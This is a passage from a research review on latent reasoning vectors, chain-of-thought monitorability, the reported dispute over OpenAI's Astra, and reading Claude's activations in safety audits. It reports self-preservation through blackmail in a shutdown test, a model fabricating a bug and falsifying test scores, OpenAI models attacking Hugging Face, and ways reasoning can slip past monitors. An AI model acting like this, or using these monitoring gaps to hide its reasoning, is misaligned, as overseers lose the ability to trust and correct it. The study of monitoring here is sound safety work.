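The paper's main result, that expected solutions can be decoded in 65% to 93% of correct cases, comes from the second row. Including numbers from the question is reasonable, since the model can still attend to them, but it makes the test easier to pass because only the intermediate results then have to be in the vectors. In three of the four models, those intermediate results are most of what a reader can recover.

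The lists are short enough that the program rarely finds a solution in them by chance. When it looked for solutions to five unrelated problems with the same number of steps, it found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. When the model answered wrongly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, though in those cases the vectors usually represented a wrong solution more strongly.

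That method requires a known solution, which a person monitoring a model would not have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried a second method that begins with the highest-ranked number at each position. If that number is 30, the program proposes calculations that would produce it, such as 10 × 3. It then edits the question and runs the model again. If the edit changes the number of crosswords Carmen solves from 3 to 6, for example, the 30 should become 60. The program makes three such edits for each proposed calculation.

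For the Coconut version of GPT-2, this produced a complete verified solution for 93% of right answers when one successful edit per step was enough, and for 67% when all three had to succeed. Across the models, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a solution for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones, so a missing solution could be a sign that the answer is unreliable. But the Coconut version of Llama had verified solutions up to 49 percentage points less often than the GPT-2 version. The test covered only 460 problems, chosen because all their numbers were different and each was a single token.

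Changing the question shows that a vector follows a particular calculation, but not that the answer depends on that vector. The model could be computing the answer from the question without using it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say their evidence is correlational.

### Does the answer depend on the readable numbers?

Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in models that should not have them. Their most useful control was a model trained on Coconut's schedule with pause tokens in place of the vectors. On ProsQA, it showed the same apparent search as Coconut. On arithmetic, its decoded tokens matched the intermediate results of the written solution more often than CODI's did. Yet it depended less on its pause tokens than CODI did on its vectors. Removing the pause tokens lowered its accuracy by only 5 percentage points, while removing CODI's vectors lowered accuracy by 16.

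Training schedules also had odd effects. A version of Coconut whose training sometimes jumped between stages scored 30.8% on arithmetic with its vectors and 39.1% without them.

These controls show that the numbers can be readable without feeding vectors back, but they don't rule out that the model uses the numbers to reach its answer. A model with pause tokens can still calculate at those positions, and it learned from the same written solutions, so it may be doing a weaker version of the same calculation.

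Aswal and colleagues also intervened on the vectors. They ran the model on one problem, inserted activations from another, and measured how far the output moved towards the second problem's. Inserting the activations at all the vector positions together had a strong effect on arithmetic in both Coconut and CODI, but no effect on ProsQA. They then looked for the directions in each vector that most affected the answer. Deleting these directions did no harm on ProsQA, but strengthening them many times over could change the answer, so they describe the vectors' influence as a matter of degree. However, the changes were far outside the normal range, so they are better evidence of what the rest of the model can respond to than of what it normally uses.

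Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on an earlier study of CODI that comes closest to testing the numbers themselves. It applied standard interpretability tools to a version of Llama 3.2 1B as it solved three-step problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then everyone recruits 2 more people. The intermediate results are 8 members and 16 recruits, and the answer is 24. The third vector decoded to 8 and the fifth to 16.

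The researchers then replaced these vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy fell when those problems had a different intermediate result but stayed the same when they had the same one, so most of the vectors' other contents could not have mattered much. Replacing the fifth vector often failed to produce the answer that matched the new number, but it worked much more often than using a random vector. This is the same kind of evidence as the swap from spider to ant in Claude. However, all the problems came from 20 templates, and the question still implied the original answer.

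All three studies decoded intermediate results in arithmetic, and none treats decoding alone as proof that a model uses the decoded information. Dilgren and Wiegreffe agree with Aswal and colleagues that the vectors are mostly unnecessary on ProsQA, but the two groups differ in emphasis. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current models largely encode understandable processes, while Aswal and colleagues want researchers to establish what affects the answer before interpreting anything. The replacement experiment supports a claim between these two, that some of the readable numbers in CODI affect its answers.

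Larger models may depend on their vectors even less. Chang, Bai and colleagues take a more favourable view of the vectors in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which studied models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that a linear formula could approximately convert the vectors into the activations for written steps. Without the formula, the highest-ranked token matched the written step 38% of the time. But removing every vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Swapping in another problem's vectors changed 2.5% of answers, while swapping in another problem's written reasoning changed 95%.

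Chang and colleagues could change up to 24% of answers with small edits to an early vector. They calculated those edits to make the right answer more likely, so the results show that changing the vector can affect the model's answer, but not what information the vector held before the edit.

### What the vectors take from written solutions

The vectors may be readable because these models learned from text, rather than because words suit reasoning. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise argues that CODI's training, which matches a student to a teacher, encourages the vectors to take on the teacher's stepwise structure. For arithmetic, most of the training solutions were also bare equations, and a model that learned only from equations could be expected to store numbers in the order the equations produce them.

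Written solutions also improve a model's answers when it uses no vectors. To separate this effect from that of the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer immediately, write out their steps or use vectors. On the logic tasks, using vectors scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering immediately. Even on arithmetic, using vectors ranged from 5.9 points better than answering immediately to 2.4 points worse, and writing out the steps beat using vectors by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A model trained to rely on vectors may therefore fail without them, even though it could have learned to answer nearly as well without using any.

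Models trained without any written steps have hardly learned to reason in vectors. Hao and colleagues trained Coconut on only questions and answers, and it solved 14.4% of the GSM8k problems, no better than a model trained to answer immediately. When Shen and colleagues stopped matching CODI's student to its teacher, the student's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. These failures are therefore little evidence of what wordless reasoning would look like.

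One experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests that CODI's vectors may hold information that the decoded tokens leave out. They trained GPT-2 to write only the kind of intermediate results that they could decode from CODI, and it solved 34.0% of the problems. Training it to write the operations as well raised this to 35.7%, still well below CODI's 43.7%. But CODI was also trained on full written solutions in its role as teacher, which could explain some or all of the gap.

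Rizvi-Martel and colleagues came closest to training a model without written solutions. They trained small networks from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. A network had to output the first category on the correct path after one vector, the second after two, and so on, but it never saw a complete written solution. These networks did seem to represent several options at once. At each intermediate step, the correct next category had the highest probability, and other categories reachable from the same point kept a substantial share.

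These networks also depended on their vectors. In two-layer networks, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the vectors. Part of that drop may result from the training, since a network that learns to name the fourth category after four vectors is unlikely to name it after none. That would explain how accuracy could fall so far below 50% on a question with two options.

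Something like Hao and colleagues' original idea can therefore occur, but in an artificial setting. The training still named every step, which would encourage the vectors to line up with names. The vectors still differ from a chain of thought, because no single token could state the whole set of options with their probabilities, even though each option has a name. A reader could describe such a vector in words, as a ranked list, but the model could not have written that list as one step.

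Ordinary language training seems to make it harder for a model to keep several possibilities open at once. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of several tokens into Pythia-1B, a pretrained model. Its last layers narrowed the possible outputs to very few, whereas an untrained copy kept them spread out. The narrowing grew stronger as pretraining went on, perhaps because pretraining teaches a model to choose the next token.

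Neither Rizvi-Martel and colleagues nor Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested models that learned to use vectors through reinforcement learning alone or during pretraining. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the usual decoding methods may fail on models with weaker ties to natural language. (Looped models, which repeat some of their layers instead of producing extra vectors, come up in the section "Reasoning that is never written down, and the case of OpenAI's Astra".)

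### Choosing when to write

A model could also write some steps and leave the rest in vectors. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) presented VITAL, which chooses between the two at every step. A small added network, the gate, calculates a probability from the current final vector. If the probability is at least 0.5, the model writes a token and continues from that token's embedding. Otherwise it feeds the vector back, as Coconut does.

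Zhou and colleagues trained the gate on examples of which tokens to write. To make these examples, they used an existing tool to score the importance of each token in written solutions. They kept the top 20% of tokens in each step and replaced each stretch of text in between with a single vector. They then improved the model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and, in some experiments, short reasoning.

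Compared with a full chain of thought, VITAL's written output contained a much larger proportion of numbers and fewer function words and punctuation marks. This pattern may come from the gate's initial training rather than from the model discovering which thoughts need words. The gate first learned from the scoring tool's choices, and that tool had learned from GPT-4's judgements of which words matter in a text. Reinforcement learning could then have changed the gate's behaviour.

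Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B that wrote the most important tokens, random tokens or the least important ones, and compared the versions on four sets of maths problems.

| What the model wrote | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All steps | 71.3% |
| Most important tokens | 65.4% |
| Random tokens | 64.1% |
| Least important tokens | 62.1% |
| Nothing (Coconut) | 62.0% |

Writing the least important tokens hardly improved accuracy, so producing text alone does not explain the benefit. But writing important tokens was only slightly better than writing random ones, and accuracy generally rose as the model wrote a larger share of its solution.

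Writing may help most with numbers because they have to be exact. A vector can lie between 40 and 44, and a small error can grow as the model repeatedly feeds the vector back. Writing "40" removes the error because every later step starts from the same embedding. When Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the vectors during reasoning, VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut, which supports this explanation. But exact values matter most in maths problems, and writing out other words might be more useful in other subjects.

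VITAL's advantage over models that write no reasoning steps is less certain than Zhou and colleagues suggest. Their CODI version of GPT-2, which writes no steps, solved only 24.6% of GSM8k, but Shen and colleagues reported 43.7%, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 42.2% from the released CODI model. VITAL's best score with GPT-2 was 38.8%, so a well-trained CODI model does better on these problems.

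## Reasoning that is never written down, and the case of OpenAI's Astra

Coconut, CODI and VITAL are small research models. The models most people use still write out their reasoning on hard problems, and developers read it to check for misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explained why this can work and warned that it might not last. Its co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Fourteen months later, some of them were arguing in public about Astra, an OpenAI model that reportedly does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

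### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A chain-of-thought monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious so that developers can block the action or look into it. Models can be surprisingly open in this text. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after falling for a hostile instruction.

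Part of the explanation is how developers train these models. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final answer and not on the reasoning before it. Stating a bad intention in the answer therefore lowers the reward, but stating it in the reasoning does not.

The rest of the explanation is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to the first layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back in.

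Suppose a model can do ten sequential steps in one pass, and a problem needs 25. The model runs out of layers after ten steps. If it writes down its result so far, the next pass can start from there, and the model finishes in three passes, leaving two intermediate results in the text. Without writing anything, it would have to guess or find a shorter method.

Korbak and colleagues add that models tend to use words with their ordinary meanings, even when training doesn't reward readable reasoning, because they first learn from human text. The paper calls the combination the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes.

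The claim about working memory follows from the network's design, while the claim about understanding only describes a habit of current models. The design allows a model to use "apple" to mean 30, and Korbak and colleagues cite older experiments in which models drifted away from legible English when they were rewarded only for their results. A model could also write out the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the harmful part in its activations, if that part is short enough to fit.

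### What must be written and what usually is

A model asked for (3 + 4) * 2 may write "3 + 4 = 7" even though it could have answered immediately. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so. The propensity can disappear if, for example, developers reward shorter reasoning or the model learns that someone is reading it. Necessity is more dependable because it comes from a limit on what the model can do.

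It is unclear how much the success of monitoring so far has depended on models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much on their habit of doing so. Exploiting a complicated flaw may take more steps than a model can fit into one forward pass, but no model needs to write "Let's hack" to do it. The most quotable examples therefore probably come from habit.

Experiments with hints help separate the two. Researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether the model follows it without mentioning it. Emmons and colleagues had found that Gemini models do this mainly on easy tasks. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated the work on 11 models from six families and found the same pattern. Models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it. Concealment was much less of a problem when the model had to do some work to use the hint, as the fixed-depth argument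 predicts.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring works better when models write longer chains of thought, and far worse when the monitor sees only their actions and final answers. This also fits the argument, but it can't show whether models write their reasoning down because they need to or out of habit, because a longer text is more likely to reveal something in either case.

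Even a perfect monitor of necessary reasoning would help only if dangerous behaviour requires such reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer. They are less sure about other harms. For instance, if a company lets a model approve payments, a harmful act may take no more thought than a harmless one.

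The more steps a model can do in a single forward pass, the fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that anyone who wants to rely on monitoring must also test what a model can do without a chain of thought, and show that it could not cause a catastrophe that way.

### How much models can do without writing

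No-chain-of-thought capability is how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer immediately. To measure it, researchers turn off the model's reasoning and show it some example questions followed directly by their answers. They may also begin its reply with "Answer:" so that it doesn't write out any working first.

Earlier sections described several such tests, including the spider question put to Claude and the competition problems that Gemma and Llama had to answer immediately. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports a 2025 finding by Balesni, Korbak and Evans that leading models can combine several facts without writing the steps.

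That paper, from July 2026, tested 13 models on two kinds of arithmetic, each time after ten examples. In one, the model evaluated expressions with five to seven nested operations. A made-up example with five is ((7 + 5) × 3 − 8) × 2 + 6, where the intermediate results are 12, 36, 28 and 56 and the answer is 62. In the other, the model multiplied two four-digit numbers.

GPT-5.2 got 23% of the nested problems and 33% of the multiplications right, while the later GPT-5.5 got 99.8% and 98.5%. If neither model wrote out any reasoning before answering, OpenAI's models went from usually needing to write out such problems to almost never needing to within a few releases. But the researchers used the models through an outside service and could not control every setting, so they warn against using the scores to rank models. A model that wrote out some reasoning despite being told not to would also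 score well.

### Gains from meaningless tokens

In the same experiments, the researchers also tested whether a model does better if it has to wait. They put filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler was identical for every problem, so it could not contain information about the answer.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
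|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The paper's summary gives 13 percentage points as the largest gain. Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, but its developer does not let outsiders insert text into its replies, and the researchers say this may have biased which answers they could count. The same applies to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The gain of about 11 points for Opus 4.5 is a safer example, though it is still small compared with what these models gain from writing out their reasoning.

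Filler tokens give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel. Multiplying two four-digit numbers, for example, involves 16 independent single-digit products. Filler doesn't overcome the fixed depth of a forward pass, because the tokens are the same every time and can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. It should therefore help less with a long chain in which each step depends on the last, although the gains on nested arithmetic show that it can help somewhat there too.

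*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* sets three criteria for what it calls invisible reasoning: accuracy must rise with filler, the rise must depend on the kind of filler, and different models must do best with different kinds. The researchers tried 17 kinds, including animal names and Fibonacci numbers. Counting from 1 to 100 helped Opus 4.5 more than any other filler but did nothing for Qwen3-235B in the same set-up. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how each model represents the tokens rather than on what they mean to a reader.

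Meeting these criteria shows that filler changes what a model computes, but the change need not be extra reasoning about the question. In one test on Qwen, accuracy at multiplication still went up when the researchers prevented the filler positions from using anything earlier in the text, so those positions could not have been working on the problem. When the filler was a list of animals or colours, another Qwen model's accuracy at multiplication fell to nearly zero because it stopped giving short answers.

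There is also some evidence that models work on the problem at the filler tokens. When Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code, probes could predict the right answer from its activations at those tokens. From layer 15 of 94 onwards, their predictions were better after filler made of animal names than without filler, though the model may not have used this information.

The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 a second rule to follow without writing out its reasoning. It had to multiply as usual but reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5%, and its multiplication on the other problems did not get worse. The rule is simpler to apply than it sounds, since a product is odd only if both numbers end in an odd digit. On harder conditions, such as a remainder of 2 after division by 3, filler made no significant difference. The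 experiment shows that a model can follow a second rule without writing about it, but it does not show anything close to a hidden plan.

Training did not easily increase these gains. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B in two standard ways, and neither made filler produce a benefit that lasted into testing.

### Running the same layers again

Making each pass deeper is a more direct way to increase what a model can do before it writes. Developers can do this by adding layers or by running the existing layers more than once. Researchers call the second method recurrent depth, and a model that uses it a looped transformer. Jonas Geiping and colleagues described such a design in 2025, and Korbak and colleagues named it as a possible threat to monitoring.

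A model might have 60 layers, of which the first ten take in the text and the last ten prepare the output. If it runs the middle 40 three times before producing each token, the calculation passes through 10 + 3 × 40 + 10 = 140 layers, though the model has no more adjustable numbers than if it ran them once.

Reasoning that is never written down is attractive partly for economic reasons. With it, a smaller model can do the work of a larger one and write less before answering.

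In the 25-step problem, a model that runs all its layers twice can do up to 20 steps in a pass instead of 10, so it writes down only one intermediate result for a monitor to check instead of two. If it runs them three times, it may write down none.

But the fixed-depth argument still applies to a looped model if the number of loops is fixed. The model's depth is then fixed too, so sufficiently long reasoning must still pass through text, though the limit is higher than it would be without loops. The limit disappears only if the model can keep looping indefinitely. For oversight, the number of loops a model runs therefore matters more than whether it loops at all.

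### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model improved its performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the technique was recurrent depth and that the source was an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't reliably read.

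Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and one of Korbak's co-authors, wrote that what was reported, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a co-author, replied that the company cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that people at OpenAI said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

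The figure is reassuring because a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 cannot do arbitrarily long reasoning in a single pass, and will have to write on hard problems. It is a weaker guide to how much reasoning Astra can do without writing, because two models of equal depth can differ a lot in how much they leave unwritten. Haiku, for example, can look up the last digit of 6 + 9 in something like a memorised table, and a model with more such shortcuts can finish a longer problem in the same number of layers.

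Many critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Some of the people Hashim describes think a company should never give up any monitorability for performance, because the rule is easier to keep if no company breaks it.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". He pointed to a case in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

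Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the year before, Pachocki had signed a paper by Korbak and colleagues, who asked developers to evaluate how well people can monitor their models, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding whether to go ahead with a new architecture. Under a code of practice in the European Union, developers report this kind of evaluation to the EU's AI Office. Pachocki has since warned against a race toward models that people can't monitor.

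OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor. In the system card, its published safety document for the model, it writes that it takes the decrease "very seriously". In a passage of the card quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, it adds that the main protection against harm from a widely used model has to be the model's own alignment, with monitoring as an extra layer. OpenAI denies both that recurrent depth caused the decrease and that it trained the model directly on the content of its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the company is playing down how much monitorability has been lost.

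People thus disagree about two separate questions, whether OpenAI should have used recurrence at all and whether recurrence is what made Astra harder to read. Pachocki had already said that monitoring could become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI's next study gave some idea of those reasons.

### Better prediction, less writing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) looked at how several stages of development affect two measurable properties of a model, its no-chain-of-thought capability and its controllability. Controllability is how well a model can change the way it writes its reasoning when told to. A highly controllable model could, for example, leave a subject out of its chain of thought while still thinking about it.

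The two measures correspond to two ways monitoring can fail. A model with high no-chain-of-thought capability does not need to write its reasoning down. Even when a model does need to, high controllability might let it make the text look innocent.

| What changes | What the study found |
|---|---|
| The model gets better at predicting text | No-chain-of-thought capability rises |
| The architecture | Some changes raise no-chain-of-thought capability |
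| Reinforcement learning | Can raise controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Can raise controllability |

Pachocki, Korbak and the other researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they still conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The result on controllability differs from an earlier one. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that controllability was low in leading models and fell with more training after pretraining. Both findings may be right, because "reinforcement learning" covers many kinds of training, and some may make a model's reasoning more flexible while others make it more rigid. But the March result is no longer a reason for much optimism about later models.

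The finding on text prediction needs a little mathematics. Before any other training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and developers measure its success by its perplexity. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigned three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

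Lower perplexity plausibly goes with more unwritten reasoning, because during pretraining the model has to predict each token in one forward pass, without writing notes of its own. If a web page contains "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" followed by 49, the model can predict 49 reliably only by calculating it within that pass. The same applies to working out the culprit's name at the end of a detective story. Getting better at predicting tokens therefore partly means getting better at reasoning without writing.

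On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scores far better than GPT-5.2.

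From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason in text. During those years, researchers also came to see the chain of thought as a safety tool. If unwritten reasoning does follow perplexity, they may have been looking at a temporary situation in which models were getting more capable mainly by writing more.

The jump in unwritten arithmetic from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 fits this timing, but perplexity may not be the whole explanation. Mowshowitz puts GPT-5.5 at about the same perplexity as the older GPT-4.5. If perplexity alone explained the jump, GPT-4.5 should be nearly as good as GPT-5.5 at answering such problems immediately. The perplexity figures themselves come from a small amount of text, and differences in how models split words into tokens can distort comparisons. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the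 shape of the graph is partly an artefact of the measurement.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post from 5 December, collected evidence from several developers. It reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of a pretrained model and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The post also argues that changes in architecture can raise this ability further.

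The most detailed account of the post's numbers is in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026). The numbers are less certain than the main claim because this source is a satirical digest written by an AI model. According to the digest, without any visible reasoning, an internal OpenAI model can complete tasks that would take a person about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). If the trend continued, models would reach an hour in 2027. The post also checked the relationship on 25 open models.

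OpenAI's graph shows Astra close to the trend, which suggests that its architecture made little difference. But OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the trend line, which pulled the line towards Astra. According to the digest, when draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one test, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. A standard deviation here is the typical scatter of the earlier models around the line.

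That is a very large gap, even if a line based on a limited number of models gives only a rough idea of normal scatter. We would expect such a gap if looping made a real difference, but it doesn't prove that looping was responsible. Astra surely differs from its predecessors in other ways, and only OpenAI could test it with the loops switched off.

The correlation with perplexity has a similar weakness. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so many pairs of abilities will rise together. But the argument about pretraining as practice makes a causal link more believable here than between two arbitrary skills, and OpenAI's own study supports it.

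According to Barlark, draganover concludes that stopping the growth of unwritten reasoning would probably mean stopping improvements in perplexity. Even that would not be enough, since developers could still increase unwritten reasoning by changing the architecture.

### Unwritten reasoning can still be in words

Astra does not write down some of its reasoning steps, but a tool may still be able to decode them as words, or a researcher may be able to describe them. News reports often treated these unwritten steps as if they were outside language altogether. Kahn, for instance, writes that some of them are not expressed in natural language, which is true of the text the model writes but leaves open whether they could be put into words.

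The experiments on Claude suggest that many such steps can be decoded. Claude never wrote "spider", 21 or 42, but the J-lens found all three. Claude also relies less on the J-space when it writes out its working, so a model that does more of its working in its activations instead of writing it out might hold some of the intermediate results in word-like form. The "odd" or "even" that Opus 4.5 needed for its hidden rule is another unwritten step with an ordinary name.

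Looping might even help keep such steps readable. Nanda argues that parts of a network benefit from a shared format, and this applies especially well to a looped model, whose layers take their own output from the previous run as input. But the format does not have to be close to words, and more runs also give a model more opportunity to combine concepts in ways that a list of tokens would not show.

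A chain of thought lists the steps in order and usually shows how one leads to the next. Even if every hidden step had a name, a J-lens readout would give only the numbers, and a translation into sentences could contain an invented method.

Moving reasoning out of the chain of thought would also change who can inspect it. An outside evaluator investigating an attack like the one on Hugging Face can read a model's chain of thought if given the text. Reading Astra's activations requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI controls. The section "Reading words from activations in safety audits" covers what developers have found by reading activations.

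Monitors that only check whether a chain of thought makes sense could miss the change. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer). As a model fits more steps into each pass, legibility could stay perfect while coverage falls. In the 25-step problem, the model would write down one intermediate result instead of two, but that result would be just as clear.

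Outsiders have few figures for tracking this so far. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural the chain of thought reads, how faithful it is, how often a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much more the monitor detects with the chain of thought than without it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four. draganover asks for one more, the relationship between a company's perplexity figures and the length of task its models can do without writing down their reasoning, and notes that OpenAI has already published it.

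## Reading words from activations in safety audits

If a model leaves steps out of its written reasoning, its developer can still look for them in its activations. Anthropic has tried this on Claude with the J-lens, which returns single words, and with NLAs, which return sentences. Both have revealed suspicions that Claude never mentioned. But a word like "fake" can reflect a plan, a suspicion or the subject of the text, and an auditor has to work out which.

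### Blackmail and the suspicion of a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests gives Claude access to a company's email. Claude learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. The test checks whether Claude blackmails the executive.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the words the J-lens returned while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the prompt, before it had written anything. When the model read the emails about the affair, the words included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first part of "blackmail". When it read the shutdown plan, they included "threat" and "survival". "Fake" and "fictional" had also appeared early in the prompt, which suggests that the model doubted the situation was real.

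To find out whether this doubt affected Claude's behaviour, the researchers deleted the J-lens directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. In its written reasoning, Claude called the situation a test in 71% of runs before the deletion and 3% after. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13 in 180, or 7%.

In most runs Claude still refused to blackmail, for reasons such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation", so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test. But the original score of zero was too reassuring, because Claude had often thought the emails were invented.

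In his commentary in Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation. Deleting these directions makes Claude less likely to *write* that it is in a test, and a model that hasn't written this may be more likely to go along with the scenario. He still expects some real effect, because Claude never attempted blackmail even in the original runs where it didn't mention a test.

There were about 52 such runs. If silence about the test were enough to produce blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 runs would be about 2%. That calculation treats the runs as independent, although they shared six prompts, so it supports Nanda's expectation but doesn't prove it. Deleting 28 unrelated words would show how much of the change came simply from disturbing the model.

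### Fabricated bugs and unspoken objections

The J-lens also returned revealing words when Claude misbehaved. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in the core of an operating system, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. At the comma where it switched to this plan, the lens returned "panic". At the verb "add", it returned "fake", before Claude had written anything about deception. In another audit, Claude edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system, and the lens returned "manipulation" as Claude wrote the false numbers.

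In an example with Opus 4.5, the reason for the model's behavior was harder to guess from the text. An automated auditor gave Claude made-up search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported invented research progress. The J-lens returned "fake", "fraud", "prompt" and "injection" at positions within the search results, so Claude had probably taken the results for a hostile instruction. Nanda found this one of the most impressive cases because he would not have thought of that explanation.

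Some unspoken reactions are harmless or even welcome. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared before the user had finished the sentence. In a different experiment, the researchers wrote the start of Claude's reply so that it chose an option Claude disliked. The J-lens returned "BUT", yet Claude still argued for the option in 88% of cases.

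A suspicious word can also have an innocent source. In one scenario, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 a wrong result, and the model reported the right one without mentioning the difference. The word "hiding" appeared in the readout of its activations as it called the tool, before it had seen the wrong result. Gurnee and colleagues think the word came from instructions that described tool calls as private, rather than from a plan to deceive.

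Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case like this in which the tool returned 492 and the correct answer was 491. Their NLA mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so they concluded that Claude had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to hide it. A separate analysis of what caused the answer showed that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that number more than on the tool's. A monitor that raised an alarm at "hiding" would have correctly flagged that Claude left something out, but given the wrong reason for it.

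### Models that researchers trained to misbehave

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model's intentions are, so researchers also test these tools on models they have deliberately given a fault.

MacDiarmid and colleagues built a model that cheats on programming tasks. They trained it first on documents about ways to cheat, then on coding tasks where it learned to cheat, and finally on examples of safe behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, including one for a function that checks credit card numbers. They started its reply with the word "I" and read the activations at that word. The J-lens returned "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while for a normal model it returned words such as "code" and "request".

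These words had already appeared after the model read the documents, before it practised cheating, so they may have reflected what it had read about as much as what it intended to do. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this result because he suspects that this kind of general misbehaviour is easy to detect.

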